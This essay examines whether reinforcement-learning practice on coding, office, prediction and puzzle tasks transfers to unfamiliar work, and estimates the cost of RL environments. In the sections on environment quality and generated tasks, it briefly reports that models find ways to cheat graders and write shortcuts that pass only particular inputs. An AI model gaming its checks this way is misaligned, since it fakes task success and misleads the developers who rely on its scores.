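A later study from the same company looked at shorter distances. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. They used reinforcement learning only, so the model had no stronger system to copy. In the tasks that changed an existing program, the reward was

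R = (requested checks passed / requested checks) × G

where G is 1 if everything that worked before still works and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, and one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature earned nothing. Partial credit matters because attempts that all score the same teach the model nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 10% chance of complete success on each attempt, that would happen to about 43% of groups of eight.

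Scores rose on all six coding benchmarks the researchers tried. SWE-Bench Pro went from 60.1% to 64.8%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where a model has to build complete systems over several hours, the trained version finished 5 of 20 projects, compared with 1 for the original. Two of the benchmarks ran the model in a harness (the software that gives it tools and instructions) that was not used in its training. The combined gains were statistically significant, and remained so on the three independent sets of tasks released after the researchers had collected their training data.

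Many of the original model's failures had been near misses. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing programs, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The trained model more often implemented the whole specification and kept track of what had to keep working. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned more about how to finish work than about programming. This is convincing evidence that coding practice helps with unfamiliar coding tasks, although it again comes from a single run by a company that built the tasks. It doesn't show whether the model would also be more careful with work outside coding, such as a contract.

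Even within programming, general practice may not replace training on a particular project. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger "teacher" model and varied the share of training examples that came from Django, a large open-source project for building websites. A model trained on 8,000 examples, all from Django, matched its teacher on Django problems. Training on examples from other projects did not produce a match, even with twice as many examples.

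The teacher produces each example by changing the code, describing the change, and then trying to reproduce it from the description alone. The researchers can select examples by how many lines of the original change reappear in the reproduction, so they don't need tests. They suggest that the specialised model does well because its weights contain the project's conventions, while the teacher has to find them in its context each time. A new programmer at a firm also has to learn its conventions, some of which can't be learned elsewhere. The result therefore supports Patel's point that jobs involve a lot of local knowledge, but the cost of about $1,300 for one codebase suggests that some of this knowledge is cheap to teach.

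### Practice and imitation

The Django models learned only by imitation, which seems to transfer less well than reinforcement learning. *SWE-RL* (2025) compares two versions of Llama-3.3-70B, one trained to resolve software issues by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers tested both on five kinds of task outside that training. On HumanEval+, which asks for short, self-contained functions, the original model scored 76.2%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 79.9%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 73.2%, even though the researchers had chosen a mix of data to prevent such losses.

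Yin and colleagues saw a similar difference. Fine-tuning their small model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%, while every reinforcement-learning run raised it. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens some of what a model already does, whereas imitation trains it to write like someone else, which can disturb unrelated skills.

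These comparisons rest on a few models, and imitation doesn't always harm performance on other tasks. The office study began with imitation and still ended with gains on every outside benchmark. But if imitation generally carries over less than practice against a grade, developers may get less transfer from training on the many jobs that produce examples a model can imitate but no automatic grade it can practise against.

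### Predicting and acting

Some of the largest gains on untrained domains come from a model that learned to predict what a computer would do. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to simulate an environment by reading a command and everything that came before it, then predicting what would appear on the screen. To test for transfer, the team trained one model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone and evaluated its predictions in four environments. Another language model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy, format and consistency.

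The model's score for terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in environments where it had not practiced, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software-engineering tools, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web searches, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for a mixture of other tools. The Qwen Team infers that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions, such as how errors spread from one step to the next.

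Part of the improvement may come simply from the model learning what a good prediction looks like. It had no earlier practice at this kind of prediction, and the gains appeared within the first 10 training steps. It can't have learned much about the contents of the web from terminal sessions, so better format and consistency may explain much of the gain on searches.

These scores also measure only prediction. The terminal experiment didn't test whether the model had become better at choosing actions, and a model that can predict an error message may not be able to fix the error.

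In a separate experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model trained on prediction, without using any tools itself, improved on seven benchmarks that required it to act. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, which tests a kind of task that was not in the training. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing settings would fail, because the server checks recipients before routes, and it changed the right setting instead. The original model got the order wrong and ran out of time.

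This is better evidence that prediction helps with action, but it doesn't show that terminal practice alone would have helped. The starting model was also an intermediate version with only part of the usual training. The released model of the same size scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval without practice at prediction, so ordinary reinforcement learning may have produced the experiment's gains anyway.

### The number and variety of environments

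Mechanize predicted that broad transfer would appear once developers trained models on thousands of varied environments. Most experiments so far have used one domain or a few hundred tasks, so their modest results don't refute this prediction. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, keep the total amount of training fixed, and compare the results on the same unfamiliar tasks.

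When Mehta and colleagues made a second and third training pass over the office study's 363 tasks, performance stopped improving and then declined. They take this as a sign of overfitting and suggest that new tasks would have helped more than further repetition. They also warn that a collection of tasks can look varied while exercising only one or two abilities. For example, a spreadsheet task and a travel booking may both mainly test whether a model remembers a constraint it read at the start. A developer could add hundreds of such tasks from different industries and get little more transfer. If so, Mechanize's prediction depends on how many different abilities the environments exercise, which is much harder to count than the environments themselves.

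### Transfer by distance

The experiments are easier to compare when sorted roughly by how much the test differed from the training. The gains in the table were measured on different benchmarks and from different starting scores, so the direction of each result matters more than its exact size.

| How far the test was from the training | Training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of work, new benchmarks | Coding tasks, then other coding tasks (Mehta and colleagues) | +4.7 to +20.0 points |
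| Same kind of work, unfamiliar workplace | Other code projects, then Django (Shen and colleagues) | Fell short of training on Django itself |
| Different subject, similar reasoning | Mathematics, then code (Hu and colleagues) | +4.8 points |
| Different environment, prediction only | Terminals, then three other environments (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | +5.0 to +11.8 points |
| Different subject, similar way of working | Office tasks, then software (Mehta and colleagues) | +5.8 and +2.8 points |
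| Different subject and reasoning, model fresh from pretraining | Chat requests, then mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | +7.6 points |
| Different subject and reasoning, mostly models with earlier training | Mathematics or code, then law, medicine and finance (Hu and colleagues) | −0.3 points |

Transfer is most reliable when the test closely resembles the training. When the two differ more, transfer seems to depend on whether they share something a model can reuse, such as step-by-step logic or the habit of checking a result. Little carries over when success depends on facts or local conventions missing from the training. The chat result is the main exception, probably in large part because the starting model was untrained.

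None of these results clearly shows broad transfer. The office study comes closest, but its office and software tasks both involve many rounds of using tools on a computer. None of the studies tested for transfer between tasks as different as coding and recognising macrophages.

This moderately supports the coverage view. A developer who trains a model on one coding task also gets some improvement on similar tasks, so fewer tasks need their own training than exist in the economy. It is hard to say how many fewer, because the experiments show improvement far more often than competence. Training on office work raised one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%, but that is still too low for an employer to use it as a programmer.

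### What small open models can show about frontier ones

Most of these experiments used models much less capable than the best systems of the day, so the results could overstate or understate how much transfer would occur in those systems.

A weak model has more easy improvements to make. If it rarely checks its work, practice at almost anything that rewards checking will help it on all kinds of tasks. Frontier models have already had a lot of this practice, so another set of office tasks might teach them little beyond office work. The gains of Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that even a very large model built for coding still had some of these easy improvements to make, but those gains were all on other coding tasks.

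On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers found that larger models represent more of what different languages have in common. The same may be true of tasks, in which case training a larger model on one task could help it more with others. Hu and colleagues did not find this effect. Within families of models, performance on the trained subject rose more with size than performance on other subjects. However, their largest model had 32 billion weights, which makes it much smaller than a frontier system.

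Open models let an experimenter change only the training in question and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this with a frontier model because they can't retrain it without its coding or legal tasks. Even with open models, the control isn't perfect. Mehta and colleagues note that they can't inspect all of their model's pretraining data, so a task that looks new may resemble something in that data.

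The small experiments are therefore most useful for showing that a kind of transfer is possible, at least in a model with that much left to learn, and for suggesting why it happens. A negative result from a model with 1.5 billion weights is weak evidence about one several hundred times larger that was trained in thousands of environments. An AI company could settle much of this by leaving one family of environments out of a frontier training run and publishing how the results changed, but such a run is expensive and the answer would be valuable to its competitors.

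## Whether released models improve broadly or task by task

Outsiders have to judge frontier systems from the models that companies release, which is difficult because the companies keep their training data secret. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on a test of contract law. Outsiders couldn't tell from the score whether practice at coding had made the model a more careful reader or the company had bought 5,000 contract exercises to train it on.

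A newly written test only partly solves this problem. The model can't have seen those exact questions, but it may have practised on thousands like them. Claude has become better at playing Pokémon, which some people take as a sign of transfer, while others suspect that companies train for any test that attracts attention. According to the channel that broadcasts its games, Claude has had no training on Pokémon, but it could still have practised on other video games.

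### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The difference would probably be larger if companies improved their models one field at a time.

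Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor in benchmark scores. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains, and so on. These sums are called components. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar cases. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

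The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were versions of Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that companies have to work on each ability separately.

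The analysis can't establish why the scores rise together, because two different explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so whatever raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and companies train for all of them.

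Suppose a company's last three models scored 20%, 50% and 80% on mathematics and 30%, 50% and 70% on law. The rank correlation is 1, even if the company produced each gain with separate training data and neither subject helped the other. A growing budget is enough to raise both scores. Release dates also inflate the correlations, since a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be more informative, but that leaves few models to compare.

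The results also depend on which models and benchmarks are analysed. The *ADELE technical blog* makes this criticism, noting that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Principal component analysis also describes only how models differ from one another, so models can have large gaps in common even when the analysis finds a strong common factor. For example, if every model fails to recognise macrophages, that task adds no variation, and the common factor looks as strong as before.

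### Similar growth at different levels

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared progress across fields by estimating time horizons on existing benchmarks. For many of these, developers had published only an overall percentage. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore assumes that longer tasks get harder at the same rate as in METR's own software tests, where doubling the length of a task multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks. This assumption let METR calculate a time horizon from an overall score and an estimate of how long the tasks take people.

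In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, computer use lags by about two years. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

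The similar growth rates fit either explanation, because companies were working on all these fields at once. The difference in levels is more informative, because whatever models learned from mathematics and code did not make them nearly as good at using a computer. Poor tools may explain part of this gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that the developers of one computer-use benchmark examined. But models also did badly on a benchmark that gave them the text of web pages. The self-driving result is weaker evidence about transfer, because Tesla's cars don't run on the language models in the comparison.

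METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it could only look at fields with benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on them. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks leave out most of the skills those jobs require.

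METR's later figures don't fill this gap, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated during 2026, covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and refers readers to the 2025 comparison for other fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. One would expect this if practice against automatic graders mainly improved the things they check.

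### Puzzles that became familiar

Another approach is to test models on tasks meant to be unlike any they have practised. In Chollet's original ARC puzzles, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help.

The ARC Prize Foundation now believes that practice has undermined the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test. A company can ask a model to generate new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the Foundation's private puzzles would be very different from one the model had practised on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours,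 yet correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. *PotARCin* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on public ARC puzzles.

The Foundation doesn't know whether companies targeted the puzzles deliberately. It concludes more broadly that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", although they now learn ways of reasoning about a kind of task as well as answers to particular questions. It thinks they can automate a field if they contain enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers.

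### Games without instructions

The Foundation's third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. A player might discover that one key moves a block, then that the block opens a passage, and later have to combine both facts with a new one. The designers avoided words, numbers and real-world symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

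Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so success on the public ones doesn't guarantee success on the rest. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

The score rewards players who learn quickly. For each completed level it is

(human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. A low score can therefore hide some success at finishing levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

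When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, though results on the benchmark may use either type of harness.

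Squaring the ratio exaggerates how suddenly the models improved, but they still improved a great deal. On the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could complete the games.

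### Practice on similar games

ARC Prize wants its official scores to exclude gains from practice on the public games or on imitations of them. It can keep the private games secret, but it can't stop a company from generating 100,000 games of its own on 64 × 64 grids. Readers can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI did this for Astra.

Chollet's measure of intelligence also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes within each game. If Astra had practised on a million similar games, it would have learned each new one quickly but be much less efficient by Chollet's full measure.

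Even so, practice on imitations could explain Astra's results only if some transfer occurred. The private games have mechanics that a company can't copy, so the model would have to apply more general habits, such as trying each key and recording what changes. That would be transfer to new rules in a familiar format, which is roughly what Mechanize hoped to get from varied environments. Moving from games to contract law would require much more transfer.

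Skill at one kind of ARC task also doesn't seem to guarantee skill at another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version of the puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games. Claude Opus 5 had scored slightly higher on the puzzles, at 97.5% and 88.3%, but 30.2% on the games. Inkling's puzzle scores may come from dense practice that carries over poorly. But the games also require a model to remember a long series of events, which may be especially hard for smaller models.

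### What the gap between harnesses implies

Both of Astra's scores came from the same trained model, so extra training can't explain the 37-point difference. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. After each move, it keeps the notes the model wrote but discards the model's private reasoning. The other harness preserves that reasoning and summarises long histories. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness.

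OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. Without these settings, it had to work out the game again at every move and eventually lost access to its earliest actions. Some of the very low scores in the spring may therefore have been due more to lost memory than to an inability to learn.

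According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to complete the games with only its own notes. The lower score is useful evidence about robustness, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and Astra lost more than a third of its score on the same games without it. But an employer would use whichever set-up worked best, so the higher score is more relevant to Astra's economic effects.

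The second harness gives the model better memory but no strategies for particular games. Some earlier harnesses contained such strategies and transferred poorly. Researchers developed those harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the others. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

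Astra's weights don't change while it plays. It worked out the rules within each session, wrote them in a compact notation of its own, and used these notes to plan later moves. This supports Amodei's view that learning in context can replace some learning on the job. However, these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which workplaces often lack. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

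Commercial games provide some similar evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Much of the existing writing about the first game would still have been useful, so this is a weaker test than an unfamiliar game would be.

### Guesses about work without a grader

Much office work has no automatic grader, and we have only rough guesses about how much practice on gradable tasks improves it. In one online discussion, a researcher put the spill-over in released models at less than 10%, where 100% would mean that ungraded work improved in proportion to graded work. Another participant considered closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. They guessed that improving a model's judgement by a given amount would typically take three to ten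 times as many olympiad problems as examples of the judgement itself.

The two guesses could both be right, because the first is about how much models have improved in practice and the second is about the cost of replacing one kind of training with another. Neither comes from an experiment. The researcher who suggested 10% also pointed out that outsiders don't know which environments companies use, so they can't tell which tasks to count as untrained.

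A critic of the low estimate replied that Claude Opus 4.5 is far better than a purely pretrained model at explaining a scientific paper or suggesting follow-up experiments. That is probably true, but companies also train their models on conversations and human preferences, the kind of training that most improved conversation in the Riverside experiments. We therefore can't infer from Claude's skill at explaining papers how much it gained from training on checkable problems.

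### A trend that already includes better environments

An argument by Ryan Greenblatt suggests that steady progress across many benchmarks could come from continued improvements in RL environments, so it may not favour the deep explanation. In 2025, some people expected AI progress to speed up sharply once companies replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought that better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, and that further improvements would mostly keep the trend going.

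He argued that a smooth trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Progress would slow if new ones stopped coming. Even if companies had only recently begun to take environments seriously, he thought they would be taking the effort from other work that was probably not much less valuable, so the overall trend would change little. He also expected AI to help build environments, but gradually, with no sudden jump in the following year.

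Greenblatt's argument is about the speed of progress and doesn't assume weak transfer, but it shows how general progress could continue without much transfer if companies buy or build enough new practice tasks each year. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the contingent world, where models improve at nearly everything as long as companies can keep paying for each improvement. If transfer is strong, progress should slow less when spending on new tasks stops growing.

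The argument also weakens Mechanize's forecast of a sudden change like the one GPT-3 brought. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but a jump on one benchmark is weak evidence for Mechanize, because scores often rise quickly once models can do the basic task, especially when the scoring formula squares their efficiency. Greenblatt accepts that real breaks in the trend happen, but he counts perhaps two in the past 20 years or so. Astra's jump would be a third only if it appeared across many fields, including some that companies had not specifically trained for.

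### Observations that would separate the explanations

Companies could make this much easier to judge, without publishing their data, by releasing a dated list of the fields in which they had bought or built practice exercises. Suppose a company first adds legal exercises in June. If its models' legal scores had been rising just as fast before then, something other than legal exercises must have produced the earlier gains. If the scores jump only after June, and rivals that added no legal exercises see no jump, the exercises are the more likely cause. One case would prove little because companies change many things between releases, but the same pattern across ten fields and several companies would be persuasive.

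Outsiders can also test models on subjects that nobody has trained for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark with no leaked questions and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen. People also pay most attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the famous examples are a biased sample.

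Researchers could reduce the first problem by inventing a subject. They might write an accounting code for an imaginary country, with its own forms, exceptions and court rulings, and keep it offline until the test. They would give it to several generations of models and to human accountants on the same day. If the models' ability to learn the code rose in line with their general scores, their training would have given them something they could reuse on unfamiliar subjects. If newer models were better at ordinary accounting but no better at learning the invented code, practice on familiar accounting would better explain their improvement. The researchers could use the test only once, because the questions would pass through the companies' servers. They would also have to keep its format private, since ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games are enough for a company to work out what kind of practice to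 build.

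## What it would take to train on every task that matters

If skill at familiar tasks carries over poorly to unfamiliar ones, developers have to supply training material for each kind of task they want a model to do. Companies already buy and sell this material, so we can use market prices to estimate roughly what it would cost to cover every kind.

### How suppliers build an environment

Suppose a developer wants a model that can book holiday flats. A supplier first builds the simulated workplace, here a copy of Airbnb with invented listings, realistic prices and working filters. The model reads a structured description of each page and acts by clicking or typing. Someone then writes the tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on given dates, and a grader that checks the model's answer. Finally, the developer trains the model on these tasks with reinforcement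 learning.

One copy of a website can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment more often contains only one task. Each coding task starts from a particular version of a particular program, which is fairly easy to set up.

Tasks also wear out. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might discard it and move on to harder ones, according to one of the people Barber and Denain interviewed. The replicas last longer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that AI companies buy a website replica once and reuse it for later models, and that they also train on records of earlier attempts. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

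### Prices and quality

Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The computing figure is an estimate by Mechanize. A customer who wants exclusive use of an environment pays four to five times as much.

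The compute used to train on a task costs more than the task itself, so cheap tasks can end up costing more overall. Suppose 30% of $200 tasks are useless, but only 5% of $600 tasks are. With compute included, each useful task costs about $3,700 if you buy the $200 tasks and $3,200 if you buy the $600 ones.

Useless tasks are common. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI write a buggy copy of a website, which is no good for training. Graders usually need many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat them. If a model never passes a task, the supplier can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible until another expert solves it without seeing the answer. One founder said finding experts wasn't very difficult, but managing them and checking their work was. Another interviewee worried that contractors would have language models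 do the work.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC, an investor in the industry, estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's spending below $500 million. The higher figure may include other kinds of environment, or Anthropic may not have carried out the plan. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data overall than Anthropic does.

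The market has kept growing. Mayfield, another investor, reports that it and Wing VC invested $40 million in the supplier Bespoke Labs, and that the data company Mercor bought a rival supplier, Deeptune. But AI companies still spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### Ten thousand years of practice

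Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize asked how much practice material developers would need if they spent as much computing on reinforcement learning as they do on pretraining. They started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person takes five minutes over each problem, the whole set represents

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

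of work without a break, which they round to six. This stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used about 6 × 10^23 computing operations. Reinforcement learning on the scale of frontier pretraining would use about 6 × 10^26, or a thousand times as many. If developers reuse each task as often as DeepSeek did, they need a thousand times as much material, or about 6,000 years of it. Barnett and colleagues settle on roughly 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right.

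They compare this with the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The comparison makes the total look much smaller than it is, because the 10,000 years of practice include nights and weekends. They equal almost 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

The model does the tasks itself, so people only need to set them and arrange the grading. Replication training would save some of that effort by checking the model's work against existing software. The estimate also depends on how often the model attempts each task. If it attempted each task ten times as often, a tenth as many tasks would use the same amount of computing.

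The calculation estimates only how much practice a very large computing budget could make use of. Even 10,000 years of practice might not make a model competent at most jobs, and developers might need less than that if they chose the tasks well.

### An illustrative bill

We can also estimate the cost by counting the tasks people do at work. Suppose the economy contains 20,000 distinct occupational tasks, close to the number in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Suppose also that a model needs 100 variants of each to learn the task rather than the quirks of one example. That makes 2 million training tasks. At the prices above, they would cost $0.4 billion to $4 billion to write and about $4.8 billion in computing, for a total of $5.2 billion to $8.8 billion.

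This is only an illustration, but the total is less than half of OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026. It is also roughly consistent with Mechanize's estimate of practice time. If each of the 2 million task variants took a person a 40-hour week, they would add up to about 9,100 years of continuous work.

Transfer would reduce the bill. If each trained task also brings k others up to standard, developers need to train on only 1 in every 1 + k tasks, so we divide the total by 1 + k. Local differences increase it. If a fraction f of the tasks needs separate variants for each of W workplaces, we multiply by (1 − f + fW):

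| Assumptions | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No transfer, no local variants | $5.2–8.8 billion |
| Each trained task brings one other up to standard (k = 1) | $2.6–4.4 billion |
| Each trained task brings nine others up to standard (k = 9) | $0.5–0.9 billion |
| No transfer, and a tenth of tasks need variants for each of 1,000 workplaces | $525–888 billion |
| The same local variants, with k = 9 | $52–89 billion |

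The total cost depends more on the number of workplaces than on the price of each task. If every task needed separate variants for 1,000 workplaces, the total would be $5.2 to $8.8 trillion. That might be worth paying to automate work that earns a large share of the world's wages, but no company could pay it in advance. However, local training may be much cheaper than these prices suggest. Shen and colleagues taught a model the conventions of one software project for about $1,300, without paying experts to write each example.

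The value of k depends on what counts as "up to standard". Office training that improves a model's programming but leaves it too weak to employ as a programmer adds nothing to k. Standards also vary between tests of similar work. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on OpenAI's banking benchmark, which consists largely of spreadsheet work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists a best score of 38.3%, by the newer Gemini 4 Argon, on a benchmark that tests whether a model can produce spreadsheet work a professional could rely on. Surge sells training data, so it benefits from tests that show room for improvement. Dividing by 1 + k is also optimistic because two trained tasks may bring the same third task up to standard.

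The cost estimate leaves out replicas of the software people use. If the tasks involved 10,000 different programs, replicas at $20,000 to $300,000 each would add $200 million to $3 billion. The estimate also assumes a model could practise every task on a computer, although many of O*NET's tasks are physical. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one experiment would cost $32,000.

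Finding and supervising enough experts may be harder than finding the money. If all the money spent on tasks went to experts earning $100 an hour, writing 2 million tasks would take them 2,000 to 20,000 working years. Jobs also change, so experts would have to redo some of that work.

### Generated environments

One way to reduce the cost is to generate tasks automatically, and software is the easiest place to do it. Programmers who fix a bug in a public project usually leave a description of the problem, the code before and after the change, and tests that show whether the fix works. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, uses these records:

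1. A program selects completed changes that have a good description and include tests.
2. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
3. The system runs the tests on the old code and again with the programmer's fix.
4. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails at first, every failing test passes after the fix, and nothing that worked before has broken.

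This procedure produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 changes, a yield of less than 5%. Another method, SWE-smith, takes working programs and inserts bugs, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes an existing test fail. Developers can use both methods on the same project and get tens of thousands of tasks without asking an expert to write each one.

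Installation is a frequent obstacle. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, cite a 31% success rate for SWE-rebench's automatic installation and a best result of 22 out of 329 on a set of difficult projects. They therefore trained a small model to do this one job. On 420 projects it hadn't trained on, the number it could install within five attempts rose from 32 to 103, almost matching GPT-5's 106. But on 80 broader command-line tasks, the number it completed within ten attempts fell from 8 to 4. A version trained without the imitation stage completed 9, so imitation probably caused the loss. The narrow model can still be useful, because every project it installs could provide practice for other models.

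Generated tasks need correct checks, because a wrong answer key rewards the model for wrong answers. In the examples above, programmers had already written the tests. Where no tests exist, developers can sometimes derive checks from how an existing program behaves. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a Berkeley thesis, reports that this helped AI translate a large library from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, with millions of inputs to check the result. On the hardest coding tasks, however, models still cheated the grader or wrote shortcuts that worked only for particular inputs.

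It is much harder to generate training tasks with trustworthy graders for a negotiation or a hospital shift. A language model could play the other negotiator, but the model being trained might learn to persuade that language model instead of people. And as Reed argues, some of the information a simulator would need doesn't exist until real people act.

### AI that does the training

Another way to reduce the cost is to have an AI collect the data and run the training, as Greenblatt suggested for small office chores. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do this. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The agent had to find training data, write the training program and submit an improved model. Pairing four models with seven benchmarks gave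 28 assignments.

In one assignment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a model with 4 billion weights to complete short Python functions. Its first training run timed out, so it cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. After nine hours, the small model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours of GPU time costs up to about $30. An AI that could train a model to recognise macrophages at that price would largely remove Patel's objection about the biologist's slides.

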